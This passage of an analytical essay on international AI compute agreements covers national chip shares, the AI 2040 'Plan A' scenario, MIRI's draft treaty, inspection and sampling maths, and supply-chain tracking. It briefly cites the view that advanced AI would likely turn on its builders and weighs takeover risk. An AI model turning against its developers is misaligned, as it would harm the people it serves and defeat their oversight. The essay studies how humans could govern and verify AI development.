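He does not propose a number of gigawatts, and equal power would not mean equal compute. Suppose each state may add one gigawatt a year. The leader uses newer chips, which provide 2.5 H100-equivalents for every 2 kilowatts, and adds 1.25 million H100-equivalents a year. The follower has only older chips, which need 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and adds about 714,000. After three years, the ratio of the leader's total compute to the follower's is about 4.4:1, compared with 3.25:1 if each had added a million H100-equivalents a year.

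The more serious doubt is whether capping new construction would be enough. If better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, existing data centres may be sufficient for one, and the leader would hold most of them. Wenger's limit would still slow the growth of everything that runs on new hardware. Its main advantage is that two governments could agree on it quickly, and it is probably the closest of these proposals to something a summit could produce.

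### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is far more detailed. It is a year-by-year scenario to 2040, which the group presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July. The plan's central aim is to delay superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped with the writing, describes the design in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In his account, an American president decides in the late 2020s that the race is out of control and proposes a joint regime to China. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. They then raise the permitted level of AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as top human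 experts, then spend years using them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, reduces Plan A to four principles in an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The first is to buy time, and the second is total research transparency, under which companies publish how they train their models. The third is to spread AI widely among companies and countries, which he expects to follow from the first two. The fourth is to keep progress reversible, which relies on a threat to destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down. Each country would regulate its own companies and could see what the others were doing. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

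#### Growth limits and permits

A slowdown of this kind still allows enormous growth. In a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the participating countries cap "total robot and compute production at 'only' 4x annual growth". The American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 250 times what the whole world had in early 2026.

Rodriguez and Cox give a lower figure, saying nations would use the scheme to limit growth to one doubling a year. That figure may refer to the whole economy, or to later years. Davidson quotes a supplement to the plan in which the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and by a factor of 1.3 to 2 from 2034 to 2040.

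Governments would enforce the caps through cap-and-trade. Each new unit of hardware needs a permit, governments issue only as many permits as the national cap allows, and companies can buy and sell them. If a country may add 3 million H100-equivalents in a year and its companies want 5 million, the permit price rises until demand falls to 3 million, and the chips go to the companies with the most profitable uses. In the scenario, demand is so high that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

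*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a similar market without national shares. It would reward companies for using compute efficiently, so that academics and small firms are not priced out. In a treaty, that reward has a drawback, because companies that must pay for every chip will work harder on algorithms that need fewer chips, and a ceiling on hardware will then limit AI capability less than the parties expected. Plan A tries to weaken this incentive by making companies publish their algorithms.

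The plan at first exempts consumer hardware such as gaming computers. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Alexander's blog, those proposing the plan would reconsider the exemption if production of consumer chips were heading for about twice its present level. They would then extend cap-and-trade to those chips, redesign them so that they cannot train AI, or both.

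#### How the shares change

According to Davidson's figures, the countries' shares change a great deal in Plan A. They would stay the same if every country's stock grew fourfold each year.

| | Before the deal | In 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| All others | 12% | 45% |

The American lead over China falls from 10:1 to 1.75:1. For that to happen in ten years, China's stock must grow each year by a factor about 19 per cent larger than America's. If the American stock doubles in a year, the Chinese stock must grow about 2.4-fold. The plan therefore needs different growth limits for different countries, and the two governments would fight over those differences.

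The simple rule of equal yearly additions gives almost the same result. If the leader and the follower in the example each add a million H100-equivalents a year, they have 20 million and 11 million after ten years, a ratio of 1.8:1. States might accept equal additions more readily than unequal growth rates.

The LessWrong reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate and sees no natural point on which the two sides could settle. China is ahead in robots, so the arguments are the reverse of those over chips. The United States would object to limits based on current robot numbers, and China would lose part of its lead under per-person limits. This could make a bargain easier, since the United States could make concessions on chips in return for Chinese concessions on robots. The reviewer would rather leave robots out of the main deal for a year or two, which would rule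 out that exchange at the start.

### Whether the leader would give up too much

Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A but worries that it would strengthen China. If the deal broke down in 2040 with the data centres intact, China would start the new race with more than half of America's compute and all the published algorithms. If both sides carried out the threat to destroy data centres, the chips each kept in storage would restore the old 10:1 ratio, but China would still have caught up in algorithms and probably in chip technology. He thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance, but he would like a version that better preserves the present balance.

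He prefers to start with a ban on building data centres and chip factories, to stop hardware growth and let AI improve slowly through software. This would avoid stockpiling chips that could make a later race much faster. The ban would also keep US compute at about ten times China's while it lasted, which makes it easier for the United States to accept and harder for China.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, by contrast, argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. Anyone who believes this will see almost any limit on American capacity as a loss.

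Kokotajlo replies that leading powers have restrained themselves before, as the United States did to get a nuclear non-proliferation treaty. He also thinks AI is far more dangerous to its owner than nuclear weapons are. He thinks that under current conditions, advanced AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them.

How much the leader should be willing to give up depends heavily on whether he is right. Suppose that a race ends in catastrophe with probability *r* and a deal with probability *d*, and that the leader wins any race that does not end in catastrophe. If its position under the deal is worth a fraction *s* of what winning would be worth, the deal is better for the leader when

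*s* × (1 − *d*) > 1 − *r*.

Kokotajlo puts *d*, the risk with a deal, at roughly 15 per cent for Plan A. If *r*, the risk with a race, is 50 per cent, the leader should accept any position worth more than 59 per cent of victory. But a president who thinks the risk is 10 per cent with a race and 5 per cent with a deal should accept only a position worth at least 95 per cent of victory, and Plan A offers far less than that. Much of the disagreement about shares therefore comes from disagreement about *r*. Better evidence about how controllable advanced AI is might do more for an agreement than a better formula for the shares.

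### Whether the follower would accept second place

Alexander thinks an enforced tie would suit China because China is losing the race. That argument supports parity or something close to it, but not a freeze at 10:1.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports the view of a commentator called Yishan that China would plausibly accept equality with America in AI but would reject a deal that made American superiority permanent. If so, Mowshowitz thinks there may be no terms that both governments would sign, since even a very cooperative American government would want a lot in return for equality. He adds that many agreements have looked impossible for this reason until the need became great enough. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, also argues that the concessions that would attract Beijing are the ones Washington is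 most likely to reject, and that Beijing would see terms that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. A treaty that specified a 10:1 ratio would be very hard to reconcile with that position. But the principle concerns rights and doesn't oblige China to demand the same number of chips. A schedule that starts at 10:1 and improves for China every year might be compatible with it.

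Friedman doubts that fear of falling behind would be enough to persuade China to join. Chinese leaders may understand the risks, he argues, and still prefer a less capable AI industry of their own to a more capable international one that exposes sensitive research and weakens the Party's control. In that case, a larger share of chips would not persuade them, because their main objection would be to the inspections.

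Japan's record under the naval treaties supports both sides, since it accepted a smaller share in 1922 but gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw. A state that is behind may accept a smaller share for a while, but the leading state should not count on that lasting for decades.

### Whether a narrower gap would help

Plan A assumes that China will see itself falling behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, questions this. Its author puts the American lead in model quality at perhaps eight months, is unsure whether it will grow, and lists industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. A rising and confident China might not think it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to save itself.

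Kokotajlo answered that if China did catch up, it would have less reason to want a deal but America would have more, because the party that is falling behind generally wants a deal more. This seems right, and a narrower gap also reduces how much capacity the leader has to give up to reach parity. At 10:1, the leader in the example has to retire 4.5 million H100-equivalents if the existing total is split equally. If the two had 6 million and 5 million, it would have to retire only half a million.

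The United States and China can currently each conclude, from different measures, that they benefit from waiting. The American share of new compute is rising, so Washington can expect a better ratio if it waits. Chinese models remain within months of American ones, so Beijing can expect to keep up without a treaty. Neither has much reason to settle early unless something frightens both governments.

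The leading country could also adopt limits before any agreement. Kokotajlo said on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that he partly regretted writing a scenario in which little happens before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States would be more likely to get an agreement if it had already put good rules in place at home. He also argues that Chinese progress relies largely on American progress, so American limits would slow both countries. But China could benefit from those limits without accepting any of its own, and the United States would have less left to offer in negotiations.

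### States with little compute

The other states together have more AI compute than China, according to Epoch AI's October figures, but none has much individually. In Plan A, these states agree to follow the rules, and they receive data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth that AI creates. Alexander describes them as observers who don't quite have a vote. He calls including them a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

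Friedman strongly disagrees, arguing that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union, which supply chips, factory equipment or data centres, would each bargain over access, exemptions and security guarantees. His argument is stronger, at least for the suppliers, because two governments can't take joint control of the world's chip supply without Taiwan or the Netherlands, where ASML is based. ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

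Some of these states may also want to build frontier models themselves. The *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that a group of mid-sized economies could pool enough existing and planned compute to build them within a few years, though keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that states pool whatever needs scale but each keep control over how it uses AI. A treaty that gave every small state a low ceiling and banned pooling would block both approaches.

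A treaty that allowed pooling would have to account for the combined total of states' allowances. Suppose each of 190 states may hold 50,000 H100-equivalents that don't count against anyone's share. Together these allowances come to 9.5 million, nearly as much as the leader in the example has, so the leader would want to know which states each of the 190 was allied with.

Most states could not afford to reach a high ceiling, so they would do better to ask for guaranteed use. Hosting a data centre brings a state jobs and some tax revenue, but the state gets computing capacity only if it reserves part of the site. A host that kept a fifth, the share G42 was reportedly to keep in the Emirates, would have 40,000 H100-equivalents from a site with 200,000. Access to someone else's models is cheaper still, but the supplier can cut it off.

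The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) suggests that revenue from auctions of AI permits could pay for infrastructure and auditors in emerging economies. This would give poorer states a reason to want the system to last and some ability to check what richer states tell them.

### Reviews

Any shares the parties set will soon look wrong because the hardware changes so quickly. A yearly adjustment by formula, with a full renegotiation every few years, would probably work better than OPEC's frequent bargaining or the naval powers' rare conferences. Constant bargaining over the shares would leave companies unable to plan a data centre that takes two years to build.

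The parties also have to decide what happens if a review fails, which should matter to the follower nearly as much as its opening share. Suppose the leader and the follower have reached 13 million and 4 million after three years of equal additions, and can't agree on what comes next. If the ceilings stay at those levels, the leader can keep its advantage by blocking agreement. If the yearly additions continue automatically, the ratio keeps narrowing and the leader has to offer something to stop it. If the limits lapse, the state with the larger chip industry can threaten to outbuild the other.

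Plan A contains little about such disputes. In its own example, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in 2031 that American regulators want to ban, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements are supposed to limit this kind of conflict, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are meant to. It suggests that the gap is probably no accident, because any procedure acceptable to one power would tend to be unacceptable to the other, and neither would want third countries to have the deciding vote. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose, that muddling through with full transparency would still be better than the current situation, and that he would welcome a better design.

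A yearly formula would at least allow routine changes without involving the presidents, but it could not settle a dispute about whether the formula itself had become unfair.

Limits are easier to raise than to lower, and Davidson uses this to argue for starting with tight limits on hardware. If the limits prove unnecessary, the parties can build more, but if the parties start with rapid growth and regret it, they have to destroy data centres and factories that people depend on. Europe's carbon market is a partial counterexample. Regulators handed out too many permits at the start and the price collapsed, but they later tightened the cap, and the World Economic Forum reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 per cent. The European Union could tighten the cap through legislation that binds its members, whereas the United States and China would each have to consent to their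 own cut.

### Replacing old chips

A freeze has to allow replacements, because chips wear out and become uneconomic to run. A new chip may be several times as fast as the old one, so the parties need to specify how many old chips it replaces.

If a freeze lets the leader replace chips one for one, it can swap 10 million H100s for 10 million chips that are each 2.5 times as fast, raising its capacity to 25 million H100-equivalents. If the freeze instead requires it to keep total processing speed the same, it can install only 4 million of the new chips. It still benefits, because its chips' power draw falls from 14 gigawatts to 8.

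The follower can do the same only if it can make or buy the newer chips. Otherwise it keeps running old chips at a higher cost, and its stock shrinks if it can't replace those that fail. A freeze between the United States and China would therefore need a clause on exports. Without one, American officials could push China's capacity below the agreed ceiling by refusing export licences.

The agreement also has to cover what happens to the old chips. If the leader sells 6 million of them to a state outside the agreement, the world's total compute increases. The agreement could require the leader to destroy them instead, or the buyer could join the agreement and count them toward its own share.

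### Trading between states

Trading permits among a country's own companies doesn't change national shares, but trading them across borders would. Suppose the leader has a ceiling of 13 million and the follower 4 million, and the follower can afford to fill only 3 million. If the follower sold the leader the right to the other million, both would gain financially, and the ratio of their ceilings would rise from 3.25:1 to about 4.7:1.

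Trading allowances is a defect in an agreement meant to preserve a balance, because the richest party can usually buy the most, although an economist would call it efficient because the chips go where they earn most. The parties could forbid sales between rivals and allow a state that does not plan to develop frontier AI to lease out its allowance for a year at a time. They would still need to limit how much any one buyer may collect. If 50 states each leased 50,000 H100-equivalents to the leader, it would gain 2.5 million on top of its own allowance.

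### New members

A state that joins later needs a share. If the total is fixed at 17 million and the newcomer gets 1 million, the leader and the follower might give it up in proportion to their own shares, about 765,000 and 235,000. They would probably rather raise the total to 18 million, which leaves their own allocations unchanged but loosens the agreement a little each time a state joins.

Alliances make it harder to admit a new state. If the newcomer is a close ally of the leader, the follower may count their shares together and see 14 million against its own 4 million, when it had agreed to 13 million against 4 million. The same problem arose under the CFE Treaty as NATO expanded. The parties could agree beforehand on a ceiling for any group of states that share data centres or models. If a member state breaks up, its successors could divide its share among themselves, as the Soviet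 successor states did in Tashkent.

### Withdrawal

Plan A does not expect its deal to be permanent. Friedman notes that it estimates a 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. Alexander points out that the nuclear treaties START and New START together lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He concludes that the parties should plan to get what they want from an agreement within a decade or two.

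Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, concessions that each side can reverse, and a fixed notice period for leaving. The naval treaties required two years' notice, which is about how long an American data centre takes to build, so the same period would let the remaining parties start building before the limits ended. The notice period would have to be longer if the leaving state had been stockpiling power equipment and empty buildings, because installing chips in a finished building takes far less time than constructing one.

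Reversible concessions make an agreement safer to join but also easier to leave. A state that has put half its chips into sealed storage can return them to use within weeks if the agreement fails, and so can its rival. A state that has destroyed them has to get replacements from the factories, which would supply the leading state first.

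## Counting the declared chips and following new ones

Each party will want proof that the other has counted its chips honestly, whatever shares they agree on. The most detailed published procedure for this count comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban large training runs but would not give states shares of computing capacity. The ban still requires a full inventory of chips, so an agreement that divides capacity could use most of the same procedure.

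### The baseline declaration

Under MIRI's draft, each party has 120 days to send a joint technical body a register of its AI chips. The register lists each site's location, the type and number of chips there, any serial numbers and the connections between the chips. The party must update it at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving chips, even within its own borders, and inspectors may watch the move.

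The register covers every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over a network. The register therefore doesn't cover two servers with eight H100s each, but it does cover three in the same building.

Every cluster above the limit must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Large data centres would stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. If a party's chips are at more sites than inspectors can handle, the technical body can require the party to move them to fewer sites.

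MIRI chose the limit of 16 H100s with training in mind. Working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, above which the draft requires monitoring, and two years to reach 10^24, above which it bans training. An agreement on national shares would have to account for the total number of exempt chips in each state. A state with 50,000 offices, laboratories and hospitals that each own 16 H100s would have 800,000 H100s outside the register. The draft forbids parties to split up clusters to escape the limit, but these owners may not be trying to escape it. The parties could estimate each state's total from sales data and count it against that state's ceiling.

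The 120-day deadline is probably realistic for listing the large sites but optimistic for moving the small clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the receiving facilities may have to expand first. They also consider a staged version, in which parties declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those above 10,000 in the following 30. Inspectors would get to the most important sites sooner, but a cheating party would have more time to move chips into sites it did not yet have to declare.

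The parties also have to decide who receives the registers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assigned this role to an international agency with a 15-member council. In the later version, the United States and China supervise the technical body, can each veto its decisions, and verify compliance in parallel. This seems more realistic, since neither country would be likely to rely on someone else's count for its security, but other states would have less reason to trust the results.

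### Checking the register against sales records

A government can compare a rival's register with what chipmakers have sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has already used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners.

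Koopmanschap and Barten present these figures as numbers of chips, but the unit must be H100-equivalents. Chinese buyers got about 1.5 million H20s alone, which is more than the figure given for all of China's chips. The world total is up from the more than 15 million reported when Epoch AI released *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and it must also be out of date by now.

Most of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents are probably not hidden. The other owners in Epoch AI's *FAQ* include government-backed projects, research laboratories, businesses that buy their own chips, and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which has 850 megawatts of data centre capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. That is a small share of the world total, but it would be a third of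 a national ceiling of 3 million.

The tracing relies partly on estimates. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide this half among them, according to its *Methodology*. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, so a chip can count as sold weeks or months before anyone switches it on. Epoch AI leaves out unsold stock and does not track which country the chips are in.

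Governments could demand much better records, for example by requiring Nvidia to report the serial number and first buyer of every chip. Inspectors could then look for each number in the parties' registers. If a number was missing from all of them, inspectors would at least know which company to question first.

Chinese chips would be harder to count. SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differ by 50 per cent. China might not trust American manufacturers' figures on American production.

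### How much a miscount matters

The deeper the cut, the more a small error in the count matters. Suppose each party destroys a fraction *c* of the chips in its register, and a fraction *m* of its real stock is missing from the register. The fraction of its original stock that it keeps is

1 − *c* × (1 − *m*).

If the parties cut their registered chips by 90 per cent, a party whose register omits 5 per cent of its chips keeps 14.5 per cent of them instead of 10, or 45 per cent more than it should. If they cut by half, the same error leaves it with 52.5 per cent instead of 50, which the other side could probably accept.

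Public estimates of China's chip stock have a much wider margin of error than the 5 per cent that some supporters of destroying chips expect intelligence agencies to achieve easily for a rival. Those supporters may be right about a country whose companies keep normal records and have had no reason to hide anything. For China, ChinaTalk's central estimate was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the upper end of its range was 4.8 million. If China declared 2.8 million, actually had 4.8 million and destroyed 90 per cent of what it had declared, it would keep 2.28 million. An honestly declared American stock of 12 million would fall to 1.2 million, so an apparently equal cut would leave China with nearly twice as much as the United States.

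China would have its own reason to worry, because the same percentage error hides more chips when the total is larger. If the American register left out 5 per cent of the country's 12 million H100-equivalents, the missing 600,000 would be more than double the 280,000 that China would keep after declaring all of its 2.8 million.

### START and New START

The parties could check registers in person by copying the treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, counted each other's long-range nuclear weapons. The first, START, was signed in 1991 and ran until December 2009. New START took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads.

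New START's parties exchanged a complete set of data every six months and, between exchanges, sent each other about 2,000 notifications a year, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026). Each missile, launcher and bomber had a unique identifier, and each side told the other when it moved one. MIRI's draft requires something close to this for chips.

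START allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year at about 70 Soviet or ex-Soviet sites, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010). New START allowed only 18, but at 35 Russian sites, so the number of inspections allowed each year per 100 sites rose from 40 to 51. Ten of the 18 were at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to protect their design as long as inspectors could still count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

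The same approach could work in a data centre. Inspectors need to count chips, read their serial numbers and confirm their models, and the operator could cover much of the other equipment while they work. For sites that are sensitive for national security, MIRI's draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that parties might resent this as unfair. Limiting inspectors' access would also make those sites the obvious place to keep extra chips.

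Under START, inspectors first carried out baseline inspections to check the initial declarations. New START omitted these because the Americans already had data from 15 years of visits. An AI agreement would begin with no such data, so its inspectors would have to work hardest in the first months, when they had the least practice.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. It did not expect START's inspectors to find every violation. It is hard to say how many hidden chips would be significant in this sense. A hundred thousand hidden H100-equivalents would be 1 per cent of a stock of 10 million and would hardly affect the balance between two states, but they might be enough to train a model that the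 agreement's supporters fear.

New START's inspections worked for nine years. The two sides had carried out 328 when the Federation of American Scientists published *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let the Americans return. According to the US State Department (2025), Russia also stopped sending data in February 2023 but promised to keep to the treaty's central limits.

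The Americans could still gather some information after that. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that they concluded from satellites and other intelligence that Russia might have exceeded its warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending its limits, the legal basis for inspections and data exchange, and each side's promise not to interfere with the other's monitoring satellites. No negotiations on new limits were active that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

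The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory any time soon. It suggests that nuclear powers could instead help each other to monitor their weapons by satellite. This might work for missile silos and bombers, but satellites cannot read the serial numbers on chips. An agreement on chips would therefore depend more heavily on inspectors than the nuclear treaties did, and governments are now less willing to admit them. MIRI's *Summary* says, correctly, that current technology would let inspectors start counting chips almost immediately, but they would still need permission to enter.

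### How many sites to visit

Inspectors can't visit every site every year, so they need to know what a random sample would catch. If a party has *N* declared sites, *K* of them have false declarations, and inspectors visit *n* at random, the chance that they visit at least one of the false ones is

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 10 false declarations among 200 sites and 20 visits, the chance is about 66 per cent. A quick approximation is 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*, which gives 65 per cent.

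| Sites visited, out of 200 | 1 false declaration | 3 false declarations | 10 false declarations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10% | 27% | 66% |
| 40 | 20% | 49% | 90% |
| 100 | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |

Random sampling is good at catching cheating spread across many sites but poor at catching it at a single site, so a party that wanted to cheat would do best to put all its extra chips in one place. A hundred thousand extra chips are easier to overlook in a data centre that already has half a million than in one that should have five thousand. Inspectors can therefore make this kind of cheating harder by visiting the largest sites every year and sampling only the rest.

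These figures also assume that inspectors who visit a false site always notice the problem. If they notice only half the time, the chance of catching the party with 10 false declarations falls from 66 to about 40 per cent. Repeated inspections raise the chance of detection. If inspectors draw a new sample of 20 sites each year and never miss a problem, they have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10 false sites within three years, but only a 27 per cent chance if there is a single false site.

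Sampling chips inside a data centre takes little work. Suppose the operator declares 100,000 chips but 1,000 are missing. Inspectors who pick 300 serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. To find chips that are present but not on the register, they have to open racks at random and check the serial numbers they find against the register.

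Finding too few chips at a declared site is as worrying as finding too many. A party that wanted a secret data centre could declare 100,000 chips at one site, install 80,000 there and send the rest elsewhere. Its declared total would be correct, so comparing it with sales records would reveal nothing wrong.

### Seals and cameras

Between visits, inspectors need some assurance that the chips stay where they are. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Inspectors can tell from a seal whether anyone has opened a container since their last visit.

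Seals would work well on chips in storage, which nobody needs to touch, but they are less practical on chips in use. A state with 10 million chips, eight to a server, would have 1.25 million servers, and sealing each one would take more than 50 times as many seals as the IAEA has. Technicians also have to open servers for repairs, and each repair would break a seal.

It would be simpler to watch the exits, since a data centre has few doors through which anyone could carry a server, and cameras there would record every load. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also describe the main purpose of cameras as making sure that declared chips do not leave. Cameras at the doors also reveal less of what a company wants to keep secret than cameras among the racks do. The cameras have to be tamper-proof, since the building's owner controls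 their power and network.

Inspectors stationed permanently at data centres could help. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, according to Scher and colleagues. Doing the same at 200 data centres would take only 400 people. They would cost very little compared with the chips, but each side would worry that some of the other's inspectors were spies.

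### From the factory to the rack

Even a perfect initial register of chips soon goes out of date if the parties do not track new ones. The world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, so after twelve months about 70 per cent of it could be missing from the register.

An AI chip passes through several companies before it reaches a data centre. Nvidia or another company designs it. TSMC in Taiwan usually makes the processor, using machines from ASML. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A packaging plant joins the two into a finished chip, and other firms then test it and assemble it into a server.

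Tracking looks feasible because several stages of this supply chain depend on very few companies or plants. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and they think only two or three plants can run the process used for most AI chips. ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. Monitors at a few plants could therefore observe nearly all production outside China.

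Monitors could also compare reports from different stages of the supply chain. Packaging and memory, not processors, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Suppose a chip model needs eight stacks of memory. If the memory makers delivered 8.8 million stacks for it and the packaging plants reported a million finished chips, 800,000 stacks would be unaccounted for, enough for 100,000 more chips. Some would have gone into chips that failed their tests. Monitors would have to count the failed chips too, because a factory could divert good chips by reporting them as scrap.

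START had a comparable check at a Russian missile plant in Votkinsk, where American monitors worked at the gate. They could watch and measure every vehicle that left and look inside any big enough to hold a missile, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They also read the unique identifier on each missile. The Bush administration agreed to end this monitoring, and New START required only that Russia give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant.

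A chip factory is much harder to monitor from outside, because any van could hold thousands of chips and the same plants make chips for phones. Scher and colleagues point out that an AI chip is easy to recognise by its large memory and specialised circuits, but these features are of little help in identifying a chip that is already boxed. Monitors would need to be inside the packaging and testing plants to record each chip before it left.

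Under MIRI's draft agreement, once monitors had recorded the declared chips, they would follow each new chip through sale and transfer until someone installed it in a declared facility. Plants that monitors cannot track would have to stop making AI chips. The draft normally allows chip sales between parties to the agreement, but not to outsiders.

The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment, because a factory can make chips for many years after its owner leaves the agreement. Even a transfer between parties needs the consent of both the United States and China. China might object that signing would give the United States a permanent veto over the equipment China needs to catch up.

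Inspecting chip factories in Taiwan would also be difficult. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors through a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for TSMC. Taiwan would still find it hard to accept Chinese inspectors in its most valuable factories, though without them China would have trouble trusting the count.

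### What China's own factories change

Most of the companies whose records make supply-chain tracking easy are outside China. The United States can ask TSMC, Samsung or Nvidia for records, but it has no such access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips. As China makes more of its own chips, records kept outside China cover a smaller share of its stock.

China's chip production is still small compared with Nvidia's, but it could matter a great deal to China's share. If an agreement let China add a million H100-equivalents a year, and two estimates of its own production were 400,000 and 600,000, the difference would be a fifth of its yearly allowance.

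Monitors in Chinese factories could settle the question, but China has a good reason to keep them out. The monitors would learn how many usable chips each plant gets from a wafer and which machines limit its output, and American officials could use that information to decide what equipment to ban. China would probably want either a limit on export controls in return or monitors who see only finished chips.

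Koopmanschap and Barten judge tracking to be technically sufficient today, because nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips and because governments could, in the worst case, halt production at the few plants that exist. But they assume that each country runs the system properly at home. They leave open how the United States and China would verify that, which is the hardest part of the problem for a treaty between rivals.

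### Chips that confirm their own location

Inspectors would have less to do if chips could prove where they are. In the usual proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the round trip was at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

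A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres. That rules out Shenzhen, though the chip could be in Singapore or across the border in Johor. Servers in several cities would narrow the area further.

The method depends on the key staying secret. Someone who extracted it could load it onto an ordinary computer in Johor, which would then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem, and MIRI's summary notes that current chips are not protected well enough to stop a well-resourced attacker. An owner could also refuse to install the software or keep the chip offline, but if a chip failed to respond without explanation, inspectors would at least know to look for it.

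Smuggling suggests that even a weak version would be useful. Large numbers of chips have been smuggled into China, which shows how easily chips disappear after a legal sale. Licences and sales records identified the first buyer but not where the chips went next. A smuggler would have to extract a key from every chip or accept that the chips would soon stop responding to checks. But a government that wanted to break a treaty would have far more money and expertise for extracting keys.

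Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing location checks and similar controls that could resist a state would take two to five years. Less secure versions could be ready within months. As of late 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. They hope that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. The parties would therefore still have to do the first count by hand.

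### Retired chips and the running balance

The count also has to cover chips that leave the stock. If a party could write off chips on its own word, it could report 100,000 working chips as broken and install them somewhere else. Under MIRI's draft, a broken or surplus chip therefore counts as working until inspectors have watched its destruction and issued a certificate. Nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission.

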